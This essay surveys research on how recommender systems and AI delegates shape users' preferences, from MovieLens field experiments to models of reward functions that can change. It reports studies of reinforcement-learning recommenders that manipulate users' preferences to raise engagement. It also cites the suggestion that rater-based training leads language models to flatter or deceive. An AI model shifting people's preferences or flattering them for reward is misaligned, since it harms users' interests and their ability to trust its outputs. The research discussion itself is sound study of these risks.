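Recommender systems are more like a delegate than a holiday quiz is, because they learn from the user and act over months, though they still leave the final choice to her. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports the best field experiment, which followed 1,006 MovieLens users for up to six months. MovieLens is a free, non-commercial website that suggests films but doesn't show them.

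For each user, they took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted she would like most and divided them at random into three equal sets with similar predicted appeal. The site could recommend films from one set. A survey asked the user what ratings she expected to give films in another set, which brought them to her attention without recommending them. Films in the remaining set got neither treatment. Users watched about 1.2 per cent of the films that got neither treatment, 1.4 per cent of those that only the survey mentioned and 3.0 per cent of those that the site could recommend.

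A recommendation more than doubled the chance that someone watched a film, and bringing the film to mind accounted for less than half of the increase. Aridor and colleagues think the rest came from information. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved the rating they expected to give toward the site's prediction. It also made them more likely to open the page with the trailer and the cast.

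None of this requires anyone's taste in films to change. When a user who already loves slow thrillers learns that a particular film is one, she changes her beliefs about that film and her plans for the evening. The finding is strong evidence that systems steer what people consume, but it isn't evidence that they change what people enjoy.

Consumption can even narrow over time while liking stays fixed, and the model in the paper helps to explain how. Users pick the option with the highest expected utility, E[*u*(*q*)], where *q* is how good the option will turn out to be for them and *u* is a function under which uncertainty counts against an option. Aridor and colleagues leave *u* general. If we take *u*(*q*) = −e^(−*rq*), a common choice, and assume a bell-shaped belief about *q*, then the user ranks options by

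expected rating − (*r*/2) × (standard deviation)²

where *r* is her dislike of uncertainty. Suppose that after a year of deliveries Ines expects a Thai dinner to rate 7, give or take 0.5. She expects an Ethiopian one to rate 7.5, but she has lost touch with the restaurants, so her standard deviation is 2. With *r* = 0.5, Thai scores about 6.9 and Ethiopian scores 6.5. She orders Thai, although she expects to enjoy Ethiopian more. To the delegate it looks as if her taste has moved, but one good Ethiopian dinner might be enough to change her order.

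Aridor and colleagues found evidence for part of this process. Watching a film made users more certain about similar films, which should make them more likely to watch those too. A recommendation alone did not make users more certain about similar films. Something like this could happen with dinners, since Ines learns a little about the next Thai meal from each one she eats, but nothing about injera.

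Ratings are harder to interpret than viewing, because the system's predictions can influence them. Dan Cosley and colleagues in 2003, and Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues in 2013, found that people's ratings shift toward a predicted rating that the system displays. Someone who sees "we think you'll give this 4.5 stars" tends to give more stars than she otherwise would. She may have enjoyed the film more because she expected to, or she may have started from the displayed number and not adjusted far enough. For Ines, the safest precaution is to hide the prediction until she has rated her dinner. Otherwise her rating will partly reflect the prediction, and the delegate will still count it as evidence that the prediction was right.

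### Assistants that talk to their users

Besides ranking options, a delegate built on a language model can explain a pick, answer doubts about it and tell Ines that she is an adventurous eater. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems help shape what people want, and that this influence grows as the systems become more personal and persistent. That seems plausible, but much of the research they cite for it is about choice, tools and media in general, so it can't be used to estimate how much an assistant would affect someone's tastes.

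Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. They come closer to an example of adaptive preferences, since the assistant clearly affected what they did. But transcripts can't show what they would have wanted without an assistant, and a message that feels foreign to its sender is nearly the opposite of a taste she has come to regard as her own.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, also distinguished what people do from what they want when they called for a new science of preferences. They thought it was evident that AI systems change behaviour, but less evident that they change preferences. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, reviewed mathematical models of how recommenders and users influence each other. They found that researchers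 had mostly used the models to predict or control effects on users, and had done less to monitor those effects in practice.

One of their toy examples shows why monitoring is difficult. In it, the time a user spends on a video equals her attention span multiplied by the video's quality. An attention span of 2 and a quality of 3 give a viewing time of 6, as do a span of 3 and a quality of 2. The company sees only the viewing time, so a user whose attention span is shrinking while the videos improve can look the same as one who hasn't changed.

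### What a trial of a delegate would need

None of the experiments above let a delegate choose people's meals, music or news for months and then measured what those people liked after the delegate was removed. Such a trial could take most of its design from these experiments.

Suppose researchers recruit people who like both Thai and Ethiopian food and give each of them a delegate that orders dinner for six months. A coin toss has to decide which cuisine the delegate favours for each person. If the delegate's own estimate decided this, Chen and Risen's problem would return in a new form. A competent delegate picks dishes that someone likes more than her first rough ratings showed, so her later ratings of those dishes would rise even if her tastes never changed. For the same reason, a company can't show whether its assistant changes tastes just by tracking how satisfied customers are with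 what it sends.

The trial would also need people who get no delegate, since tastes drift even without one. A group that orders its own dinners from the same restaurants would show how much the act of choosing matters. Another group could receive the same dinners as the delegate's users but know that a lottery had picked the meals. If tastes moved only among people who believed that the software understood them, the cause would be that belief rather than repetition.

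Every participant should eat both cuisines several times at the start and at the end, state before each meal how much they expect to enjoy it, and rate it afterwards without seeing a prediction. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset (2024)* also collects expectations before consumption, which lets researchers separate what people believed from what they then did. Participants should also make some real choices from a full menu. Franklin and colleagues note that people judge a thing differently when they compare it with an alternative than when they consider it alone, so Ines could rate Thai higher than she used to and still choose Ethiopian. It would also be worth asking her at the start which changes in her tastes she would welcome.

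The most informative measurements would come after the researchers switch the delegate off, perhaps one month and six months later. Adaptation like the fox's should vanish almost at once, a learned taste should last, and a habit might fade as new dinners replace the old ones. These results would not be enough to settle every case, but they would give some evidence about which of Ines's possible histories is common.

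Such a trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between two groups, using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, researchers need about 230 people in each group. For a difference of 0.40, they need about 100. Researchers need this many people at the final measurement, so they must enrol more to allow for those who drop out. In the MovieLens experiment, 290 of the 1,452 people who enrolled explicitly opted out before the end. In a trial of dinners, the people who are sick of curry will probably leave first. Unless the researchers keep measuring them, the results will make the delegate look better at changing tastes than it is.

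## Whether a learner can tell an adapted taste from an accurate prediction

Ines's delegate has only one customer, so it can't run a trial with hundreds of people. It would have to work out from the record of her dinners whether it discovered her taste for Thai food or produced it. If every dinner on record is Thai, nobody could tell, however long the record is.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

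An invented model, with fresh numbers, shows why. Suppose that Ines's liking for a cuisine, out of 10, depends partly on how often she has eaten it lately:

liking = base + 3 × (the cuisine's share of last month's dinners)

In the habit world, her base rating is 5 for Thai food and 6 for Ethiopian. A month of eating only Thai adds 3 to her rating of Thai, so she now rates it 8 and would rate Ethiopian 6. In the discovery world, repetition has no effect on her. She tries some good Thai cooking, discovers that she likes it at 8, and still rates Ethiopian 6.

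| Ines's liking | Habit world | Discovery world |
|---|---|---|
| Thai, after a month of Thai | 8 | 8 |
| Ethiopian, after a month of Thai | 6 | 6 |
| Thai, after a month of Ethiopian | 5 | 8 |
| Ethiopian, after a month of Ethiopian | 9 | 6 |

A delegate that sends only Thai food receives a rating of 8 in both worlds, so the rating isn't evidence for either world over the other. The delegate observes only the sum of the base and the effect of repetition, which could be 5 + 3 or 8 + 0. Asking Ines which cuisine she prefers wouldn't help, because she would sincerely answer "Thai" in both worlds.

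Even her first few weeks, which look more informative, may not distinguish habit from discovery. In the habit world, her ratings climb from 5 to 8 by a tenth of a point per dinner, over about a month. Discovery can take a month too, if she has to work through the menu to find the dishes she loves.

A month of Ethiopian food would tell the worlds apart, because she would end up rating it 9 in the habit world and 6 in the discovery world. So in the habit world she was content with Thai at 8 and would have been happier with Ethiopian at 9. Her satisfaction was real, but it didn't show that the delegate had served her as well as it could. (This assumes that a 9 from someone used to Ethiopian food means more enjoyment than an 8 from someone used to Thai, which is plausible but hard to check.)

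Sending a single Ethiopian dinner, the usual remedy for thin evidence, would not help here because Ines would rate it 6 in both worlds. Sending one a month would raise her rating in the habit world only to 6.1, a change too small to distinguish from the ordinary noise in her ratings. The delegate has to send a long run of Ethiopian dinners. In the habit world, she would enjoy the first twenty less than Thai dinners, by 21 points in total, and would come out ahead only at the forty-seventh. In the discovery world, she would lose 60 points of enjoyment over the month and gain nothing.

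Over a year, the switch would gain her about 320 points in the habit world, so the test is worth running if the delegate puts the chance of that world above roughly 16 per cent. The delegate could stop the test early if her ratings hadn't moved after a couple of weeks. But a delegate that only tries to please her each evening would never start the test, because Thai is the safer choice every evening.

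Sending both cuisines in equal numbers doesn't solve the problem either. In the habit world, Ines's liking would then be 6.5 for Thai and 7.5 for Ethiopian, averaging 7, which is worse than a month of either one. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives a simulated example in which measures of engagement and diversity fail to identify good recommendations when tastes can change. In the dinner model, a company that rewarded variety would favour the plan Ines enjoys least.

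The month-long test also assumes there are only two possible worlds. Curmei and colleagues model the familiarity effect much as the dinner model does, by moving a person's preferences a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever she has just been shown. They also model two alternatives. In one, enjoyment drifts back to a personal baseline whatever the system recommends. In the other, liking rises after a pleasant surprise and falls after a disappointment. If Ines's enjoyment drifts back to a baseline, she might give Ethiopian food a 9 in the first week, as a welcome change, and a 6 by the fourth. A delegate that stopped after a week would conclude that it was in the habit world. Curmei and colleagues don't claim that any of their models fits data from real recommenders, so a delegate would have to learn which one applies to Ines as well as how strong the effect is.

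### Predictions that make themselves true

In the habit world, the delegate's first guess determines which food Ines comes to prefer. If it predicts that she prefers Thai and sends Thai, her liking ends up at 8 for Thai and 6 for Ethiopian. If it predicts that she prefers Ethiopian and sends that, her liking ends up at 9 for Ethiopian and 5 for Thai. Either prediction comes true if the delegate acts on it, so accuracy is no reason to have predicted Thai rather than Ethiopian.

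In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth. They observe that people find it hard to fault a true prediction, and harder to fault a run of them, even when nobody knows why the predictor does so well. Their main point is that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals". An ordinary mistake eventually produces a surprise that gives someone a reason to investigate, but the delegate's wrong guess about Ines never did. King and Mertens argue that without error signals it is harder to hold anyone accountable for the outcome, and that these prophecies so often turn into feedback loops because nobody corrects them.

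In a model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, good ratings are almost worthless as evidence. They describe a person's preferences by an arrow *p* and each item by an arrow *q*, both of length 1. Her rating of an item is the product *p*·*q*, which runs from −1 for total dislike to 1 for a perfect match. Each time she consumes an item, her preferences turn toward it if she likes it and away from it if she doesn't:

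new *p* ∝ *p* + *η* (*p*·*q*) *q*

where *η* sets how fast she changes. If a recommender keeps sending one item that she likes even slightly, her rating of it converges to 1. For example, with *η* = 0.1 and a first rating of only 0.2, the rating reaches about 0.96 after thirty servings. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising ratings is nearly trivial in this setting, since the recommender only has to find something the person doesn't dislike and repeat it. A delegate with a near-perfect record might therefore know almost nothing about what she liked to begin with.

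Real people don't behave quite like this. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom works in the opposite direction, and Curmei and colleagues count it against a model if it predicts that people end up consuming one type of content almost all the time. But the model doesn't have to fit everyone to undermine the inference from high ratings to good service, as long as it might fit Ines.

Dean and Morgenstern also present conditions under which a learner can recover someone's initial preferences from her ratings, even though each recommendation changes the preferences it helps to measure. Their method works backwards through the changes, so it requires a rule for how her preferences change. In the dinner model, the delegate could likewise subtract 3 from Ines's 8 to recover the base of 5 if it already knew that a month of repetition adds 3 points, but it can't learn that number from the Thai dinners.

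Many systems couldn't represent the possibility that habit changed Ines's taste. Dean and colleagues point out that a common recommender design describes each viewer by a list of numbers and implicitly treats that list as fixed. A delegate built this way can only treat Ines's 8 as evidence of a taste she already had.

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, the philosophers Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that systems whose predictions influence the world create new responsibilities for developers, companies that deploy them, regulators and policy-makers. They think researchers on algorithmic fairness have concentrated on bias and discrimination and paid little attention to self-fulfilling predictions.

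In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) make a second complaint, about the standard account of what recommenders are for. As they describe it, a recommender estimates a user's preferences and uses the estimates to find things that are good for her. They argue that this account implicitly relies on the preference satisfaction view, and that researchers haven't worked out the theory behind it. They say most research on recommenders has no coherent view of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and borrows from economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since superseded.

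Ines's case supports the complaint. In both the habit world and the discovery world, the company can truthfully say that it estimated her preference correctly and satisfied it. Yet it has done much better by her in the discovery world, where 8 is the most she could have had. To explain the difference, the company would have to decide whether a preference it produced counts in its favour, and an accurate estimate doesn't settle that.

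### Menus that depend on past choices

A delegate that offered Ines a choice every night would learn more than one that ordered for her. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a recommender that shows a person a menu of *k* out of *n* items in each round. The person picks one. Her memory records each item's share of her picks so far and determines a score for every item. She picks from the next menu with probabilities proportional to these scores.

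Suppose that after Ines's month of Thai, the delegate offers her one Thai and one Ethiopian dish each night, and she chooses by this rule, with her liking as the score. On the first night she picks Thai with probability 8/(8 + 6), or 57 per cent, in both worlds. She keeps picking it 57 per cent of the time in the discovery world, but in the habit world each Ethiopian dinner makes the next one more likely, and her choices settle at about 45 per cent Thai. Offering both dishes every night would therefore eventually show which world she is in without making her eat one cuisine for a month, though the gap is small enough that it could take several months of dinners to detect.

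The recommender can't produce every pattern of choices in this setting. If Ines liked all dishes equally and always had two to choose from, she would pick even a dish that was on every menu only half the time. The patterns the recommender can produce also depend on her memory, so some are possible only after particular histories. Agarwal and Brown therefore concentrate on patterns that the recommender could produce from any history by mixing menus in the right proportions.

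They measure success by regret, which is how much less reward the recommender collects over *T* rounds than it would have from the best pattern in some comparison set. Their algorithm has regret of order *T*^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero as *T* grows. The guarantee covers patterns that are available from any history and varied enough. It requires that every item keep some minimum chance of selection, however little of it the person has had, and that a learner can predict the person's preferences after any history from their behaviour near one particular history. The second condition holds for some simple families of functions.

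Without such restrictions, the recommender can fall far short of the best fixed mix of menus. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can avoid this, even one given the person's exact preferences. In their proof, doing well late in the process requires making the right irreversible commitment early, when the recommender has no way to determine which one is right.

They also show that a recommender may need exponentially many rounds to learn what a person would want after several very different histories, even if it has the unrealistic power to make her pick any item and read her current preferences directly. This is because she has to live through each history, and her memory gives equal weight to everything she has ever chosen. After 300 Thai dinners, Ines would need 300 Ethiopian ones to bring Thai down to half of her memory, and then 600 more Thai dinners to bring it back up to three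 quarters. In the dinner model, one month of Ethiopian food was enough because she remembers only the last month.

*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) studies people whose memories fade. Each round multiplies the weight of earlier choices by a factor *γ*, so the person effectively remembers about 1/(1 − *γ*) rounds. With *γ* = 29/30, for example, that is about a month of dinners. If the memory is long, the learner no longer needs preferences to come from a simple family. It needs only to know that small changes in memory cause small changes in preference. If the person's liking for an item also rises roughly in proportion to its familiarity, and her memory is short compared with the whole process, the recommender can do nearly as well as almost any pattern of choices. The paper also shows that without some such structure, a closely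 related problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast general method for it and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

These results concern the recommender's reward, which could be advertising revenue, and don't guarantee that the person does well. For her, the 2024 result is slightly alarming, since it implies that someone who mostly comes to like what is familiar can be led to like almost anything. A delegate that orders for Ines has even more control. Agarwal and Brown observe that if the menu contains only one item, the person always "chooses" it. The delegate therefore determines her whole history of choices and never sees her choose between the two cuisines.

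### Learning how preferences move from logs

A company has other customers, and some of them will have had the Ethiopian months that Ines missed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed to use records of this kind to estimate how a new recommender would change people before anyone deployed it. Their method has four steps:

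1. Collect logs of what each user saw and chose under earlier recommenders.
2. Assume a rule for how people choose given their preferences, such as that they are more likely to pick what they like more.
3. Train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from her history. Nobody can observe the preferences, so the training rewards estimates that would explain her next choice.
4. Simulate the new recommender. The network generates a choice, adds it to the history, estimates the preferences that follow, and repeats.

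To judge the simulated changes, Carroll and colleagues listed a few preference changes that they considered fairly safe, without trying to define good ones, and measured how far a recommender departed from them. One crude standard was that the user keeps her initial preferences. The other was what they called natural preference shifts, ideally the changes in someone who knew about all the available content and controlled her own development. Since no such person exists, they used the preferences that a user would develop if a recommender showed her items at random.

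In the dinner model, this standard separates the two worlds. If a coin toss picked each of Ines's dinners, in the habit world she would rate Thai 6.5 and Ethiopian 7.5. A Thai dinner that she rates 8 is worth 6.5 by those preferences, and the gap of 1.5 is a sign of the delegate's influence. In the discovery world she rates Thai 8 either way, so there is no gap. But a month of Ethiopian food in the habit world also produces a gap of 1.5, because it raises her rating from 7.5 to 9. The gap measures how much the delegate changed her tastes but doesn't show whether the change was for the better.

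The experiments used simulated people, partly because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. Carroll and colleagues gave the simulated users a rule, adapted from economics, under which people gradually adopt more convenient preferences, and trained the network on 7,500 short histories. They then compared recommenders that maximised engagement at each step with ones trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method used here to maximise engagement over a longer run. Some versions were also penalised for moving people away from the safe changes. The scores below measure how engaging the chosen items were under three sets of preferences. Because of rounding, the sums differ slightly from what the columns add up to.

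| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning got the most engagement but scored 35 per cent below the short-sighted policy overall, because it drove users toward preferences that made them easier to predict. The short-sighted policy shifted preferences in the same direction, but less, and scored 40 per cent below the penalised version of reinforcement learning.

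The penalised policy succeeded partly because Carroll and colleagues trained it on the same three measures they used to score it. It also achieved about 30 per cent less engagement than plain reinforcement learning. They designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would benefit from shifting people's preferences, which may not be true of every real product. The results show that the method can detect and reduce manipulation where it exists, but they don't measure how common it is.

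Carroll and colleagues also trained one plain and one penalised policy entirely on simulated interactions with the learned network. The plain policy scored 7.17 by the network's estimate but only 3.36 by the simulated users' true preferences, while the penalised policy scored 15.15 and 15.52. The network's estimates ranked the two policies correctly but more than doubled the score of the plain, manipulative one. A company could therefore have used the network to choose between these policies, but it could have been badly misled if it had relied on the network to certify a single policy as harmless.

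In the dinner model, a delegate needs patience to find the 9, because it has to accept several weeks of lower ratings. But in these experiments, patience also gave reinforcement learning systems an incentive to change people's preferences. A patient delegate that moved Ines to Ethiopian food because she would enjoy it more would send the same dinners as one that moved her there because the restaurants paid more.

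### What later work has measured

The method has a weakness that matters more with real customers. The network can learn how a month of Ethiopian food affects someone like Ines only if the logs contain such months, and in practice most people who had them already loved Ethiopian food. A rating of 9 from them may reflect that earlier taste rather than an effect of the month, which is the problem Chen and Risen found in Brehm's experiment. The economist James Heckman had described a similar problem around 1981, that it is hard to tell whether past choices cause later ones or both come from an existing taste.

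Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, faced this problem when they fitted a model to two million Netflix users in the United States and about 7,000 titles. The model treated each person's current taste as a function of what she had watched. To separate the appeal of a title from the effect of recommending it, they used variation in what the algorithm happened to show otherwise similar users. They then checked the model against an experiment that randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories. Its predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with the experiment's results.

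So a company's own records can show how much recommending a title increases viewing, provided that the recommendations vary for reasons unrelated to taste. But Zielnicki and colleagues say that they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating Heckman's two explanations. This is sensible for a company that wants to predict what people will watch, because a model can predict Ines's next Thai dinner equally well in the habit world and the discovery world. But someone who wants to know whether the delegate served Ines has to distinguish between the two worlds.

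*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) surveys algorithms that learn from data how users' preferences change. It finds that these algorithms make recommendations more effective, but that the effect of the recommendations on users' preferences remains unclear.

### A baseline that disappears

To say that a delegate changed Ines's tastes, we need to know how they would have developed without it. In a simulation, researchers can run the same person twice, with and without the delegate. With real people, they have to find a substitute for the run without the delegate, and every substitute gets worse as delegates become common.

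A random recommender is the most direct substitute, but its users would get worse recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that switching Netflix to random recommendations would cut engagement by 16 per cent, which gives a company a strong reason not to try it on many customers for long. Random selection also differs from choosing without a delegate, because nobody choosing their own dinner picks at random from everything on sale. The result depends on what is on sale, too. In the habit world, if more than two thirds of the dinners in the draw are Thai, even the "natural" Ines comes to prefer Thai, so a company could move the baseline by signing up more Thai restaurants.

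One could instead compare people before and after a system arrives. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) did this with the book site Goodreads, which introduced recommendations in 2011. It found no clear or immediate change around the launch. The variety of genres in users' activity declined gradually after 2012, which might be due to the recommender, but the catalogue and the users' histories were growing at the same time. Similarly, if Ines's tastes narrow over five years with a delegate, some of the narrowing may just come from being in her thirties. Kanwal and Tran add that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so one person's past may be a poor guide to how she would have changed without the delegate.

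Switching the system off doesn't restore the earlier situation either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them, so the effects on engagement persisted after the campaign ended. A researcher who looked only at the later behaviour could easily have attributed it to a lasting change in the users, when part of the change was in the recommender. Ines and her delegate would both have changed. If she paused the delegate for a month, she would start the month with a taste for Thai food, and the delegate would resume with a model trained on that taste.

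The remaining option is to compare users with people who have never had a delegate. While such people are still common, a company can randomly choose who gets a delegate first and compare the two groups. Once nearly everyone has one, the only people without one will be those who refused. They probably care more than most people about choosing their own dinners, which would make them a poor comparison group.

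Even people without delegates may not show what life without delegates would be like. If delegates send most of the city Thai food, some Ethiopian restaurants will close, and friends will suggest Thai when they go out. Someone who orders for herself will then eat more Thai too. Comparing her with Ines would show the effect of having a delegate in a city full of them, but not the delegates' combined effect on everyone's tastes. To measure that, researchers would need whole towns that got delegates later than others, and a record of what people there liked before the delegates arrived.

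## Which of a person's successive preferences a value learner should serve

Even a delegate that knew exactly how Ines's tastes would have developed without it would have to decide whether to serve her January taste or her December one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this decision for a system assumed to know what a person wants at every point and how its actions would change those wants. They still found no rule that works well in every case, which suggests that better measurement alone won't settle which taste to serve.

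Their opening example is Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so it has to go against either her earlier request or her current one. The case gets harder if the assistant learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She then ends up truly satisfied, but in a way her earlier self might have found horrifying.

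### A model with a reward function that can change

Engineers often describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function scores each outcome by how good it is according to a person's preferences at a given time. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The standard model has a single reward function that never changes.

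Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- a set *S* of states of the world;
- a set *Θ* of cognitive states, each of which includes whatever affects how the person evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set *A* of actions;
- a transition rule *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* and cognitive state *θ* to *s*′ and *θ*′;
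- a reward function *R*(*θ*, *s*, *a*, *s*′) for each cognitive state *θ*.

Two cognitive states can therefore give the same event different scores, and the system's actions help to determine which cognitive state comes next.

In an invented example, a delegate chooses whether a listener hears current hits or whole albums in each of ten periods. The listener starts with her original taste. A period of hits gives her the adapted taste, and a period of albums restores the original one.

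| Listener's taste | A period of hits | A period of albums |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 |
| Adapted | 8 | 3 |

Ten periods of albums are worth 60 by the original taste, and ten periods of hits are worth 50. By the adapted taste, the albums are worth 30 and the hits 80. No policy is best by both tastes, so the example is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

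The ambiguity remains even if we treat the listener's taste as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that takes it into account. Someone still has to decide whether her earlier or later tastes should count when scoring the present period. Scoring each period by her taste at the time is only one possible answer. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any answer, provided that the state includes the whole history. Designers can therefore use standard methods to optimize for any answer, but they have to choose the answer themselves.

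They say a policy influences the person if her reward functions develop differently under it than they would if the system did nothing. This includes unplanned side effects. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences her.

If the delegate does nothing, the listener chooses for herself. Suppose she plays half hits and half albums in every period, which leaves her original taste unchanged, and the effort of choosing lowers her reward by 1 point a period. She then gets (5 + 6)/2 − 1 = 4.5 a period by her original taste and (8 + 3)/2 − 1 = 4.5 by the adapted taste, so her total is 45 by either reward function.

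Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, *θ*(*t*) is the listener's taste in period *t*, *a*(*t*) is the music in that period, *θ*(*H*) is her final taste, and Σ sums over the periods.

| Objective | What the delegate tries to maximise | What it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(*θ*(*t*), *a*(*t*)): each period scored by her taste at the time | Hits: 5 + 9 × 8 = 77, against 60 for albums |
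| Final reward | Σ *R*(*θ*(*H*), *a*(*t*)): every period scored by the taste she ends up with | Hits: 80, against 60 |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(*θ*(0), *a*(*t*)): every period scored by the taste she started with | Albums: 60, against 50 |
| Natural shifts reward | Each period scored by the taste she would have had by then without the delegate | Albums: 60, against 50 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only among policies that leave her tastes to develop as they would have without the delegate | Albums: 60 |
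| Myopic reward | *R*(*θ*(*t*), *a*(*t*)) for the present period alone | Albums: 6, against 5, every time |
| Privileged reward | Σ *R*(*φ*, *a*(*t*)), where *φ* is a taste the designers consider the right one | Albums if *φ* is the original taste, hits if it is the adapted one |
| ParetoUD | No total: no possible taste may do worse than without the delegate, and none could do better unless another did worse | Hits in at least three periods |

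### Judging each moment by the taste of that moment

The argument for real-time reward is that the person who hears the music should be the one to judge it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective because they add up a user's engagement at each step, and her engagement depends on what she likes at the time.

The problem is that changing the listener can earn more points in the long run. Over *H* periods, hits earn 5 + 8(*H* − 1) = 8*H* − 3 points, while albums earn 6*H*. Albums earn more if there is only one period, but hits earn more from two periods on, and their lead grows by 2 points with each further period.

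Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two reward functions, *θ*₀ at the start and *θ*₁ after a change that the system can cause but not reverse. The case must be finite and involve no chance. Let *r̄*(*π*, *s*, *θ*) be the average real-time reward per step that policy *π* earns in the very long run, starting from state *s* and cognitive state *θ*. The theorem supposes that some policy *π* satisfies

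*r̄*(*π*, *s*′, *θ*₁) − max *r̄*(*π*₀, *s*₀, *θ*₀) > *ε*

where *ε* is a positive number, *s*′ is the state just after the change, *s*₀ is the starting state, and the maximum is over all policies *π*₀ that never cause the change. If so, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon, meaning the number of steps the system plans for, is long enough. In words, if the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one, a system that looks far enough ahead will change her.

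The proof uses a policy that goes straight to the point where it can change the person, changes her and then follows *π*. Any loss from doing this is fixed, so it matters less to the average as the horizon grows. With a long enough horizon, the policy has a higher average than every policy that does not change her.

The listener's change is reversible, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to her case. But a delegate that plays only hits never lets her taste revert, and her long-run averages of 8 and 6 lead to the same result.

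Real-time reward can even override a preference that a person never loses. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person rates being left alone at 5 points and an intervention at 0. After the intervention changes her, she rates them at 25 and 20, so she still prefers to be left alone. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points, while intervening nine times and then stopping earns 185.

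The argument that the intervention makes her happier is convincing only if the two sets of scores use the same scale. If adapting has just made her a more generous rater, so that her 8 now stands for no more enjoyment than her 5 did before, then ten periods of hits are worth 50 on the original scale and albums are better. A delegate that sees only the ratings can't rule this out.

### A delegate that doesn't look ahead

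Myopic reward is supposed to remove the motive for such investments. A delegate that considers only the present period won't give up anything now for a later gain, so it plays albums for a listener with her original taste, which keeps that taste as it is. But if she starts with the adapted taste, the same delegate plays hits, which keeps that taste in place too.

A short horizon also doesn't prevent influence that brings immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now but leaves users disillusioned and less engaged later. A one-step recommender will show it, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the later drop in engagement, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also make new kinds of influence worthwhile, so no single horizon is safe. In one of their constructed cases, influence is the best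 policy for horizons from 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender might choose each video separately, based on the predicted length of the user's whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. That prediction depends on what the recommender will show next. If the company keeps retraining the recommender on the sessions it produces, and its predictions are accurate enough, its policy approaches that of a far-sighted system.

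Much of today's training is closer to myopic reward than to long-term reward. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), existing reinforcement learning methods for language models consider only people's immediate preferences. *Position* adds a commercial reason. Companies' metrics reward quick, satisfying interactions, but companies rarely measure later effects on users, which would also be hard to train on.

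Users could look ahead instead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person whose deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive side decides for how long. In one example, someone at work wants calm music but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens for twenty minutes when the platform plays the singer and for ten when it plays something calm. She has to turn the singer down more than half the time to make calm music the better choice for a platform that maximizes listening time.

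She gives up some enjoyment with each refusal, so refusing is worthwhile only if she cares enough about what the platform will play later. Shirali shows that the algorithm effectively aligns users with its own objective if they look less far ahead than a critical horizon. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens this horizon considerably. But in his model, a user's preferences stay fixed throughout a session. The listener in the ten-period example has a harder task, because after one period of hits she no longer wants to refuse them.

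### Judging the whole history by one taste

Under final reward, a person's last self judges everything that came before. This can seem reasonable because people often refine their views over time. Training language models on human ratings resembles this objective in that a rater usually judges an answer after reading all of it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models flatter or deceive people, because an answer that wins the rater over gets a good score however it did so.

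Final reward gives the delegate even more reason to change people than real-time reward does, because it gives no weight to the earlier self's objections. If the delegate has only one period to fill, real-time reward favours albums, since the original listener rates albums 6 and hits 5. Final reward still favours hits, because the listener rates them 8 once hearing them has changed the listener's taste.

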